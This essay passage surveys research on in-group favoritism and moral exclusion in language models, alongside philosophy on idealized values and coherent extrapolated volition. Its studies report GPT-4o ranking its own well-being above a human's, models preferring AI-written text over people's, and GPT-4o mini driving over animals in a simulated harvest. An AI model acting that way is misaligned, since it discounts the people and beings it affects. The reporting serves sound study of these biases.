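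AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace and others, 2024) makes a related argument about differences in what people value. It describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient producers of pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. Bob and Sally, by contrast, agree about what is good and disagree only about who should have it.

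Carlsmith considers the hope that selfish and partial wants can be fully satisfied. A person can use only so many houses, and after that might start spending money on other people. Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that still needs evidence, and asks whether, if it helps with humans, one could build an AI whose wants can be fully satisfied too.

If he is wrong to be so wary, the difference between a small weight and none becomes very large. Suppose a man divides a million units between his own family and strangers, again with logarithmic returns, and gives strangers a hundredth of his family's weight. The strangers get about 9,900 units, far more than group B got from a fair division of 120. Greater wealth can therefore make up for a small weight, but if he gives strangers no weight, they get nothing however rich he becomes.

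Parents may be right to favour their own children, but an AI system has no children, so it is less clear what it should do with a partiality learned from people. It might favour its user, as a lawyer favours a client. Developers want some of this partiality, because a product that gave its user's requests no more priority than anyone else's would not be very useful. But a good lawyer won't help a client poison a neighbour's well, and refusing for the neighbour's sake requires giving the neighbour's interests some weight.

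### What developers have written down

AI companies have begun to publish documents that describe the values they want their models to have. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training its model, Claude, and the document is the company's "final authority" on what it wants from Claude. Carlsmith (2026) said in a talk at Yale Law School, published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, that he works at Anthropic and helped to write the document, but was speaking only for himself.

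In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says that by good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct values. This may help with omitted concerns, since a model with good judgment could notice a consideration that nobody had listed. It is less obviously a safeguard against restricted scope, because a slaveholder could care genuinely about his family and neighbours, and apply that care with practical wisdom, without extending it to the people he enslaved.

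The constitution also lists values for Claude to weigh against one another. An essay in Lawfare counts at least fourteen, among them privacy, the rule of law and individual well-being, and criticizes the list for having no particular order, which leaves Claude to work out the weights. Its other criticism, which is closer to a question of scope, is that Anthropic has taken a Western, liberal view in which the autonomous individual is the basic unit of moral concern. Someone who believes that ancestors or a river have claims of their own might well agree. But if only individuals can suffer or benefit, treating them as the basic unit leaves nobody out, so the dispute is partly about what kinds of thing can have interests.

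Anthropic is unsure whether the scope of moral concern should include Claude. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which the company says it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, or "what kind of weight its interests warrant" if it is. Answering the first question would not settle the second.

Late 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, said that the company's models should never help anyone commit genocide, persecution or forced labour. Absolute limits like these work much like the guaranteed minimum for group B, since they protect people whatever weight a model gives them. They would forbid a model to help with the worst of what the Virginia planters and the SS did, but would not stop it from giving slightly worse advice to some people than to others, or from overlooking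 a group when helping to plan a budget.

A published document can only show what a company intends, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. Finding out whose interests a model actually takes into account therefore requires testing it on questions where the groups that people tend to leave out could be harmed.

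## In-group favoritism in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text that people have written, and people tend to write more kindly about their own groups than about others. Researchers have tested whether models show the same favoritism in their tone, in their choices about who gets benefits or survives, and in their stated views about who has moral status. A result on one of these is weak evidence about the others, because a model could describe a group politely and still leave its members out when allocating a budget.

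### Sentences about "we" and "they"

The largest study of tone, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024), tested 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each model wrote 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers called it in-group solidarity if the "We are" sentences were more likely to be positive, and out-group hostility if the "They are" sentences were more likely to be negative.

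Hu and colleagues gave 56 of the models only the opening words "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the difference in plain percentages is smaller. If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of its "We are" sentences would be. All but four of the 56 models showed solidarity, and all but six showed hostility.

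Human-written sentences from web collections that developers use for training had the same slant. The corresponding figures were 68% and 70%, and most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average. The models had apparently picked up this slant from their training text.

Many of the 56 were *base* models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) and on people's judgments of its replies (preference tuning). In matched comparisons, instruction tuning reduced hostility but not solidarity, and preference tuning reduced both. However, chat models tend to answer a bare "We are" with an offer of help, so the researchers put a random sentence from the web before the request. Some of the difference may come from that change. A few models could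 handle both prompts, and the longer one made some of them less biased and at least one more biased.

The team also trained three older model families, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. This raised the figure for solidarity from 86% to 361% and the figure for hostility from 83% to 550%. The researchers repeated the training on the smallest GPT-2 model with parts of the data removed. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us" or half of the negative ones about "them" made little difference, but removing all of both brought the model's bias back to roughly its original level, or below it.

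The pattern also appeared in real conversations. In about 25,000 sentences from two public collections of chats, the chatbots' in-group sentences were 80% more likely to be positive, and their out-group sentences were 57% more likely to be negative. The pattern was stronger in users' sentences, where the figures were 86% and 158%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, ran a similar test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models and found both in-group solidarity and out-group hostility in all of them. For the tuned models DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan, the odds were about 40% higher on each measure, and base models were more hostile. Written Mandarin has an ordinary word for "they" and a feminine one. The base models' odds of a negative sentence were 10% to 30% higher after the feminine word than after the ordinary one. Most tuned models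 showed no such gap, but for Qwen3-8B it was about 50%. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in the published version of the paper, also measured toxicity and found that tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment but had less effect on the gap in toxicity, so a model can apparently learn to sound pleasant on average and still produce more of the worst sentences about outsiders.

### A "we" with no fixed group

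A person who writes "we" usually means a group she belongs to, but when a base model continues the words "We are", the text has no particular author, and the group can change with every sentence. In the examples that Hu and colleagues print, one GPT-2 model completes the sentence with "a group of talented young people", and a BLOOM model produces an apology to a customer for some inconvenience. Companies and clubs often start sentences this way when they describe themselves, so some of the positive language after "We are" may be advertising.

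The group a model favors also changes with its training and instructions. After training on Republican posts, the small GPT-2 model wrote that "they" were "the evil Democrats", and after training on Democratic posts it compared "them" to Trump supporters. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect just by telling five models (Llama-3.1, Grok-3.0, GPT-4.1, Gemma-2.0 and DeepSeek-3.1) to consider themselves conservative or liberal. GPT-4.1 scored 45 out of 100 for hostility with no persona, 69 as a liberal and 87 as a conservative. Conservative personas were more hostile to out-groups than liberal ones in all five models, and liberal personas were generally at least as warm about their own side as conservative ones were about theirs.

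GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and its scores differed from human scores by an average of 12.6 points, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. The larger gaps show how these models portray American partisans, which may differ from how partisans really are. They are poor evidence that GPT-4.1 itself favors either party.

Experiments with several models working together also suggest in-group favoritism. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) included agents with false identity labels and attributes the group effect to the labels that agents could see in their prompts.

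### Dividing points

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested much newer models, 15 from OpenAI and three Claude models, and had them give away points instead of writing sentences. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, as in Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys. In one version, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other and could keep none. In another, it could keep points for itself, so giving points away left it with fewer.

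Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the outsider. The first two numeric columns below give the effect of showing the labels to agents with no history. For the last two, Chen hid the labels, made giving costly, and supplied an invented record of ten earlier rounds.

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving is costly | Each group had favoured itself | Own group had favoured the other |
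|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

A group label alone had a large effect on many models when giving was free, but a much smaller one when it wasn't. The three newest models in the table, Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly in both cases. But Astra and Sonnet 5.5 strongly favored their own group when the record showed everyone else doing so, and favored the other group when everyone else did that instead. Chen concludes that the models conform to the behavior they observe and have no lasting attachment to a group. Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, since it copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favoritism.

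Individual conduct also affected giving. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider. The size of these effects depended on the prompt's wording, particularly for weaker models.

After a record of mutual favoritism, most of the GPT-5 models gave outsiders nothing. They may still have placed some weight on outsiders' interests, since even a slight preference for one's own group could produce this split, as with the survey respondent who gives all the money to his sister. The points also couldn't be exchanged for anything, so no outsider went without something they needed. The same models gave outsiders more after a different record, so whatever weight they placed on outsiders' interests was not fixed.

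### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at higher stakes. They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". From many such answers they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number chosen so that outcomes with higher numbers are the ones the model tends to pick. For *N* lives from country *X*, they fitted the curve

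$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves have the same height. If both curves are equally steep, the rate is the same for any number of lives. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. In a separate comparison, it put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

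Even at face value, a rate of ten to one discounts people's lives without excluding them from moral concern. If they had zero weight, $a_X$ would be 0 in the formula and the curve would be flat, so saving a thousand people would be no better than saving one.

The main criticism is that the comparison forces the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated it with GPT-4o and 11 countries on a scale that included "No preference", and the model chose that answer for every pair. Without the neutral option, a ranking of countries reappeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that between 48% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral when they could answer that two options were equal or that it depends.

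Forcing a model to choose can produce a ranking even if the model is indifferent, but this doesn't easily explain a rate of ten to one. A model indifferent to nationality might always break ties in favour of Japan, but it should still choose five Americans over one Japanese person. The neutral answers could also be misleading, because a model could have learned that "No preference" is the polite reply. GPT-4o gave both sets of answers, and neither is obviously its real view. A model that has to ration something will be in a situation closer to the forced choice, though it may also have information about each person's needs.

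Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such rankings influence anything else a model does. For seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, they fitted rankings of policies and of lives by nationality, religion and animal species. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. A model that cared about the outcomes it ranked highly might have tried harder for them. Other models, judging blind, preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

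The models could vary their effort, since telling them outright how much good work mattered produced the better entry 77% of the time, and offering to fund something harmful made entries worse. So the rankings do not seem to work like goals that a model pursues on its own. That eases the worry that a model might secretly work against Americans, but it is less reassuring when a hospital asks a model to rank patients, because ranking is then the assigned task and the model needs no motive of its own.

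### Text written by models

A language model's natural in-group may be other language models. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), models chose between two descriptions of a product or an academic paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They mostly chose the model's description. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents making economic decisions could come to discriminate against humans in general.

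A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable tendency for a model to prefer its own writing to another model's. Possibly the models favour AI systems as a group, or they just prefer a style that many of them share. A preference for a style requires no concept of a group and is compatible with giving human writers full moral weight, but it could still harm them considerably. If a hiring program prefers polished machine prose, applicants who write their own letters will lose jobs whatever the reason for the preference.

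### What models say about animals

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) collected 1,003 statements of the kind people make without thinking, such as praise for new buffalo-hide boots. They asked 17 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminated by species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

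The judgments followed Western custom. Models condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat, and were much more protective of rabbits than of sheep. Newer models were not consistently stricter. Claude Sonnet 4 condemned 21% of the statements, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30%. These answers do not measure how much weight the models give animals, because many people who accept leather boots would still object to someone beating a cow.

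Dilemmas are more informative about how much moral weight models give to humans and animals. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expressed slightly less speciesism than people do on a standard questionnaire, but they chose to save one human over several animals more often than people do. When the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for either species, and they tended to save a more capable animal over a less capable human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may be weighing cognitive capacity instead of species. If so, compared with most people, the models would give more protection to clever animals and less to people with severe intellectual disabilities.

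When asked for longer texts, models often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that such tests do not measure what a model does when it can act using tools.

### Paying to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over the animal, which used no extra fuel, or swerve, which usually used two units out of about 200. Hitting a rock used up ten units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they evidently understood the controls.

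One briefing said that the team's score would depend partly on whether the driver behaved as a moral agent, but did not define moral behavior. Under that briefing, GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4% of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini killed 98.8%. Without the mention of morality, every model killed at least 84%. Adding four points about how the tractor worked weakened the moral instruction. With those points in the briefing, Claude Sonnet 5 killed 18% of the animals instead of 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39% instead of 4%. Adding irrelevant text of the same length had no effect.

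All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, the reverse of the pattern in the longer texts that Jotautaitė and colleagues collected. Farm animals belong to somebody, so the models may have been protecting property, as Olmsted's planter was. GPT-5.6 Sol steered around almost everything, including hay bales, and its messages mention avoiding damage to the bales. Its low kill rate is therefore weaker evidence of concern for animals than a low kill rate would be in a model that hit the bales but avoided the pigs.

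The game comes close to testing whether a model gives a being zero weight. A model does so if nothing that happens to the being ever changes the model's choice, even when it could spare the being without giving anything up. No study described here has shown this for a group of people. Tone doesn't measure weight, the exchange rates imply that some people get less weight, but not zero, and the outsiders who received no points lost nothing that mattered.

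GPT-4o mini comes closest to excluding animals from moral concern. About 22% of detours in the game used no extra fuel. If that share held for GPT-4o mini, its overall kill rate implies that it drove over the animal in at least 94% of those cases, even though its briefing asked it to behave morally. A model with an overall kill rate of 84% could have spared nearly three-quarters of the animals in those cases.

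GPT-4o mini, a small, older model that answers without reasoning first, drove over the hay bales as readily as the animals. It messaged the other drivers, "Heading over the pig, delivering crops!" It may have given no weight to the pig's welfare, or it may have treated the word "pig" as another obstacle in a game about corn. Its choices would look the same in either case, and a real tractor controlled the same way would kill the pig.

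## Would reflection remove the exclusions?

A developer who doesn't want an AI system to copy people's exclusions might try to give it the values people would have if they thought harder. *Idealization* means working out what someone would value with more knowledge, clearer thinking and greater consistency. An idealized slaveholder would know how much his slaves suffered, and would have noticed that he demanded for himself the liberty he denied to them. One might hope that he would then let them go. Put generally:

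1. People exclude a group arbitrarily only because they believe something false or are being inconsistent.
2. Idealization removes false beliefs and inconsistencies.
3. So idealized values would exclude nobody arbitrarily.

The argument depends largely on what "arbitrarily" means. If an arbitrary exclusion is by definition one that rests on a mistake, the argument is sound but leaves open whether someone could exclude a group without making a mistake. The argument can reassure a despised group only if "arbitrarily" means something like "because of a feature, such as race, that has no bearing on whether someone can be harmed". It then includes a claim about what real people are like, which could be false.

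### Exclusion as a factual mistake

Clough and Loges defend something close to the first step in *Racist Value Judgments as Objectively False Beliefs*. They argue that we learn to call people "lazy" much as we learn to call things "green", through experience of the world and communication with other people. They conclude that whether someone is lazy is a matter of fact, as is whether his race has anything to do with it, and that racists get these facts wrong.

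The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah described someone who seems to make no such mistake. His *intrinsic racist* prefers people of her own race simply because they belong to it, and nothing she learns about the talents or virtues of others gives her a reason to treat them the same way. Clough and Loges reply that when we ask such people why they dislike a group, they usually say that its members are lazy or stupid, which evidence can refute. They add that an intrinsic racist needs a way to tell the races apart. Genetic differences within the groups we call races are larger than the average differences between them, so any line she draws will put some people on what she would consider the wrong side.

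Asking most racists for their reasons probably does expose a factual error. Alexander Stephens, for example, based his whole defence of slavery on a claim about race. But the point about sorting people is weaker, because a crude rule can still work. The Nuremberg Laws classified people mainly by their grandparents' religion, and officials applied them without a sound theory of race. Someone who excludes foreigners can check passports, and someone who excludes animals can easily tell a chicken from a human being.

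Clough and Loges also recommend appealing to values that people already hold. In 2003, researchers e-mailed more than a thousand Los Angeles landlords who were advertising apartments, and signed each message with one of three names. Of the replies to Patrick MacDougall, 89% were positive, compared with 66% for Said Al-Rahman and 56% for Tyrell Jackson. An American who cares more about freedom than about equality might be troubled to learn that Jackson is less free than MacDougall to live where he likes. But this gives him a reason to change his mind only if the freedom he cares about includes Jackson's.

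An earlier experiment may show a similar limit. Researchers aired a broadcast in one city that urged people to give a higher priority to equality and "a world of beauty". According to Clough and Loges, the broadcast brought in larger donations to related organizations from viewers who already rated those values above average.

### Consistency

Singer thinks that reasoning leads people to extend moral concern beyond their own group. A man who wants a larger share of the food has to give his neighbours a reason, and "because it's for me" won't persuade them. If he says he is hungry, he has given a reason that could apply to anyone, including people in the next valley. To those people, "because it's for us" sounds no better than "because it's for me". Singer compared starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because people who do so may end up somewhere they never meant to go.

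People who favour their own group can stop short of impartial concern without contradicting themselves. The principle that everyone should put their own people first applies to every group alike, and someone who accepts it can agree that strangers should favour one another over him. Singer's argument works against people who claim that their group matters more from an impartial point of view, but many who favour their own group have never claimed that.

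The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar start from particular cases. They describe *consistency reasoning*, in which someone notices that she judges two cases differently although she sees no morally relevant difference between them. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) explains that, in their view, she must then either live with the inconsistency or "revise the less tenable response". Campbell and Kumar expect this to widen moral concern when people have accurate beliefs about what a group is like and how others treat it, and can reason together. For example, a woman who would report her neighbour for keeping a dog in a crate too small to turn around in might learn that many breeding sows live that way, and start to object to that too.

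Or she might decide that she had been sentimental about the dog. To be consistent, she must judge the two cases alike, but she could do that by changing either judgment. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, complains that most ethicists who reason from cases are not very explicit about how they resolve such conflicts. George Fitzhugh, the Virginian who likened Black people to children, made his defence of slavery more consistent by arguing that white labourers would be better off as slaves too.

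There is limited evidence that people change their minds through consistency reasoning. Rehren and Blunden found that Campbell and Kumar cite only three papers for it, all about the order in which people read moral dilemmas. In one, participants judged cases in which someone saves five people but kills one. In some cases he kills that person through direct physical contact, such as a push, and in others the death is a side effect of an action such as flipping a switch. Participants were more likely to rate the two kinds of case the same if they read about the push first. Campbell and Kumar take this to mean that participants saw no relevant difference between the cases and adjusted their second answer to match their first.

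Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have several other explanations for the result, and that these dilemmas have little to do with equality or inclusion. If Campbell and Kumar are right about the experiment, it also raises a problem for the hopeful argument. The consistency of people's judgments depended on which case they read first, so two people could reason in the same way from the same cases and still disagree.

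Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They mean progress across whole societies, whereas the argument that reflection would remove the exclusions is about what people would think under better conditions than most have ever had. A more direct test is to have people reflect on beings they usually exclude from moral concern, then see whether they treat those beings differently.

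### An hour on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran a test like this in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, and the rest read one by Singer on giving to charity. Each group discussed its essay for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a related video. The students later filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and the team obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

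Cokelet and Singer expected the students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy substantially less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but report eating it about as often.

| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
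| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| The same, after the class | 45% | 52% |

Schwitzgebel was wrong, because a reading and one class discussion cut these meat purchases by about an eighth, which is impressive for so little teaching. But more than half of the students who studied meat still did not agree that eating it was unethical. Longer reflection might have persuaded more of them, or the reading and discussion might already have persuaded nearly everyone who was open to persuasion.

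It is also unclear whether the arguments caused the drop in meat purchases. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and all those who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians, some of whom told their students so. In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), 730 students read Rachels's essay, and half of them also saw a video with footage of factory farms. Faunalytics, which summarized the study for animal advocates, reports that 39% of students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. The share ranged from 0% to 81% across discussion groups, although all had read the same essay. Teaching assistants thought social pressure probably explained some of the difference. Meat purchases fell again, but the team had receipts for only 113 students.

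The students may also have been unusually easy to persuade, since most Americans already believe that farmed animals suffer. A student who cares a little about pigs can take that concern more seriously after an hour's discussion. The experiment is weaker evidence about someone who starts with no concern for pigs.

### Fanatics and other consistent people

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgment must be willing to apply it to himself. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a Nazi who wants to exterminate Jews and then learns that he is Jewish. Hare thought most Nazis would then give up their principle. But a *fanatic* would agree that he and his family should die too, so Hare could not accuse him of inconsistency.

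Hare thought such fanatics were very rare. He later argued that someone who fully imagined what his victims wanted would come to want, just as strongly, to be treated that way if he were in their place. A fanatic would then need an extraordinarily strong ideal to outweigh the wishes of millions. Most people probably do respond in something like this way when they vividly imagine what others want, but Felix Landau wondered what the Jews digging their own graves were thinking and felt no pity.

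The philosopher Sharon Street discusses a purer case, an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and his aims are fully consistent. Street thinks people's reasons depend on their own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has no reason to stop. She also argues that he would be very unlike any real human being.

The two examples show that knowledge and consistency don't guarantee concern for others, so the hopeful argument has to rely on something most people share, such as sympathy. Neither example shows that many people would keep their hatreds on reflection.

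Partiality is a more common obstacle than fanaticism. In the survey of 60 countries, respondents favoured people close to them only slightly less when asked what would be morally right. A mother who thinks she should put her children first is not making an obvious error, and there is no reason to expect more knowledge to change her mind. She still gives other people some weight, but the same reasoning can lead to giving them none.

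Some people expect that careful thought would narrow their moral circle. They may think that helping distant strangers leaves too little for those who have been loyal to them. They may also think they owe nothing to beings that can never return a favour, such as fish or people in the distant future. Someone might decide that his sympathy for strangers is an accident of evolution that he would be better off without. Singer has argued that the evolutionary origins of some moral intuitions are a reason to distrust them. If that kind of argument discredits loyalty to kin, it seems to discredit sympathy for strangers too.

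Consistency also does less to extend moral concern to beings very different from us. A woman who thinks pain is bad whoever feels it can't consistently ignore the pain of foreigners. But she may not be sure that what happens in an injured squid is the thing she meant by "pain", and she could learn everything about the squid's nerves and still not know whether her concern should cover it.

### Safety and institutions

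In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain inclusion largely by the conditions in which people live. They argue that people evolved to adjust their attitudes to outsiders according to the danger outsiders pose. When groups carry unfamiliar diseases or fight over scarce food, and no institution can keep the peace, people who are wary of strangers tend to do better. In safer and healthier societies, where institutions let strangers cooperate, caring about them is less risky. Propagandists exploit this tendency by portraying a group as violent or diseased even when it poses no threat.

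If Buchanan and Powell are right, frightened people need security at least as much as they need arguments. This partly helps the hopeful argument, because people would presumably be safe while doing their idealized thinking. But it also means that people's surroundings may affect their conclusions as much as their reasoning does. With the same books and a thousand years to think, a person might include everybody if their city were at peace but not if it were under siege.

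Most of us would say that people think better when they are safe. Someone who distrusts outsiders could answer that safety makes people naive about their enemies. Telling him that people who feel safe reach kinder conclusions wouldn't persuade him, because he thinks those conclusions are wrong.

### Different ways of reflecting

Carlsmith raised a general version of this problem in a 2021 essay. Suppose people ought to value whatever idealized versions of themselves would value. Then there is no independent truth against which to check the method of idealization, and different methods can give different answers. In one of his examples, a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it might call it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. Being fully informed seems to require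 reading the book, but doing so might end her concern for everyone else.

She could avoid the problem by using whichever method she now prefers, but people may be torn between methods, and some would prefer one that protected their existing beliefs from challenge. If she instead asks which method her idealized self would prefer, her reasoning is circular. Carlsmith points out that many methods would produce someone who approved of them, including some we would call brainwashing.

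If the method included empathy, a slaveholder who followed it would seem more likely to free his slaves. Carlsmith asks what would justify including empathy if knowing all the facts is not enough. Someone who adds it because it makes people more inclusive has already decided that they should be more inclusive. That decision may be right, but it is his own moral view rather than a result of neutral reflection.

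Carlsmith allows that different methods might still agree on a lot. For example, he doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would want to torture cats. Perhaps nearly everyone's idealized self would also refuse to torture a child of another race, but agreement about fish or computer programs seems much less likely. Carlsmith also thinks we don't have to obey our idealized selves. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self's values.

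### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI act on the idealized wishes of all humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI would model people's minds and how they influence one another to work out what people would want if they were better informed, thought more quickly, were closer to who they would like to be, and had matured together for longer. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not.

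Fred also decides to kill a man named Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. He hopes to stop hating people one day. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

That works because Fred wants to be kinder than he is. Karl Kretschmer, the pharmacist in the Nazi killing unit, saw his revulsion at the shootings as a weakness and tried to overcome it. If he had become more the person he wished he were, he would have been a more effective killer. Yudkowsky could reply that Kretschmer also believed false propaganda about Jews, and that the AI would correct those beliefs. It is difficult to say whether his wish to be harder would have survived the correction.

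In Yudkowsky's first account, a strong and settled wish shared by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one shared by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Before he finished the paper, he decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting instructions.

He also gave a reason to expect hatred to drop out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. This is encouraging for groups whose wishes the AI counts, but a hated group that is small or isn't counted can't do much to cancel the hatred of others. Indifference is a separate problem, because people who feel nothing about a group still have a reason to oppose its wishes when these conflict with their own.

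### The 80% and the 20%

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of humanity were kind, or would become kind on reflection. The other 80% might agree to let anyone with enough computing power do anything with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". Among the people whose wishes counted, this would disadvantage only those who cared about fairness. The 80% might also disenfranchise the 20%, or make sure they grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility".

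Even so, he refused to rule it out in advance. Extra rules make the system more complicated and error-prone, and they might forbid something that made more sense than their author realized. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. He also thought that programmers who adjusted the system until it gave the answers they liked would in effect be taking over the world.

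To test his plan, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and feared making a mistake. He would not want them to write their own morality into it, so he concluded that he should not write in his. But he would accept a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off, but not steer it.

This is a strong argument against giving an AI one person's complete moral code, but a weaker one against giving it a few basic guarantees. As in the example of 120 units, even a small guaranteed minimum can protect a group the AI gives no weight to. Al-Qaeda's programmers and their enemies might also each want the other side to adopt a ban on torturing or disenfranchising anyone. Yudkowsky himself guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights if given the choice. But if the 80% are as selfish as he feared, they may not add one that protects anybody else.

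### Whose volitions to extrapolate

Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He took seriously the idea that animals matter, and listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that might one day horrify us as slavery does. But his plan would protect animals only as much as humans, on reflection, wanted to protect them.

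Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares extrapolating only human volitions to extrapolating only men's. After enough thought, men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own, but they might not, so hardly anyone would accept that plan if women could be included directly. Moret argues that animals would face a greater risk, since people tend to care more about those who resemble them and already cause animals immense suffering for the taste of meat.

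Future digital minds could be worse off still. Someone could copy them cheaply and in enormous numbers, and it might be hard to tell whether they were suffering. Moret thinks even a small chance of suffering on that scale is a strong reason to count their wishes directly.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes a more favourable view of starting from human preferences. According to Moret, Russell argues that people's preferences already include some concern for animals, and that an AI would act on that concern less short-sightedly than people do. He also thinks it would be hard to justify building an AI that cared more about animals than people themselves do. Russell's approach might protect animals fairly well if people neglect them mostly because they don't think about them, but it would protect them much less if people thought carefully and still preferred cheap meat.

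Moret's alternative, *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, would ask what all sentient beings would agree they want after long thought in better conditions. It would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and future beings would join once they existed. Moret rejects the simpler rule of satisfying everyone who would exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and let them outweigh everyone else. Under Moret's rule, those already included would decide which new minds to create, knowing that the newcomers would get a say.

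Yudkowsky defended the human-only version in 2016, and Moret answers several of his reasons:

| Yudkowsky's reason for starting with humans only | Moret's reply |
|---|---|
| It is simpler. | Extrapolating one person would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that would be better. |
| We could be wrong about which other beings deserve moral concern. | Even a small chance that a being can suffer is a reason to include it. |
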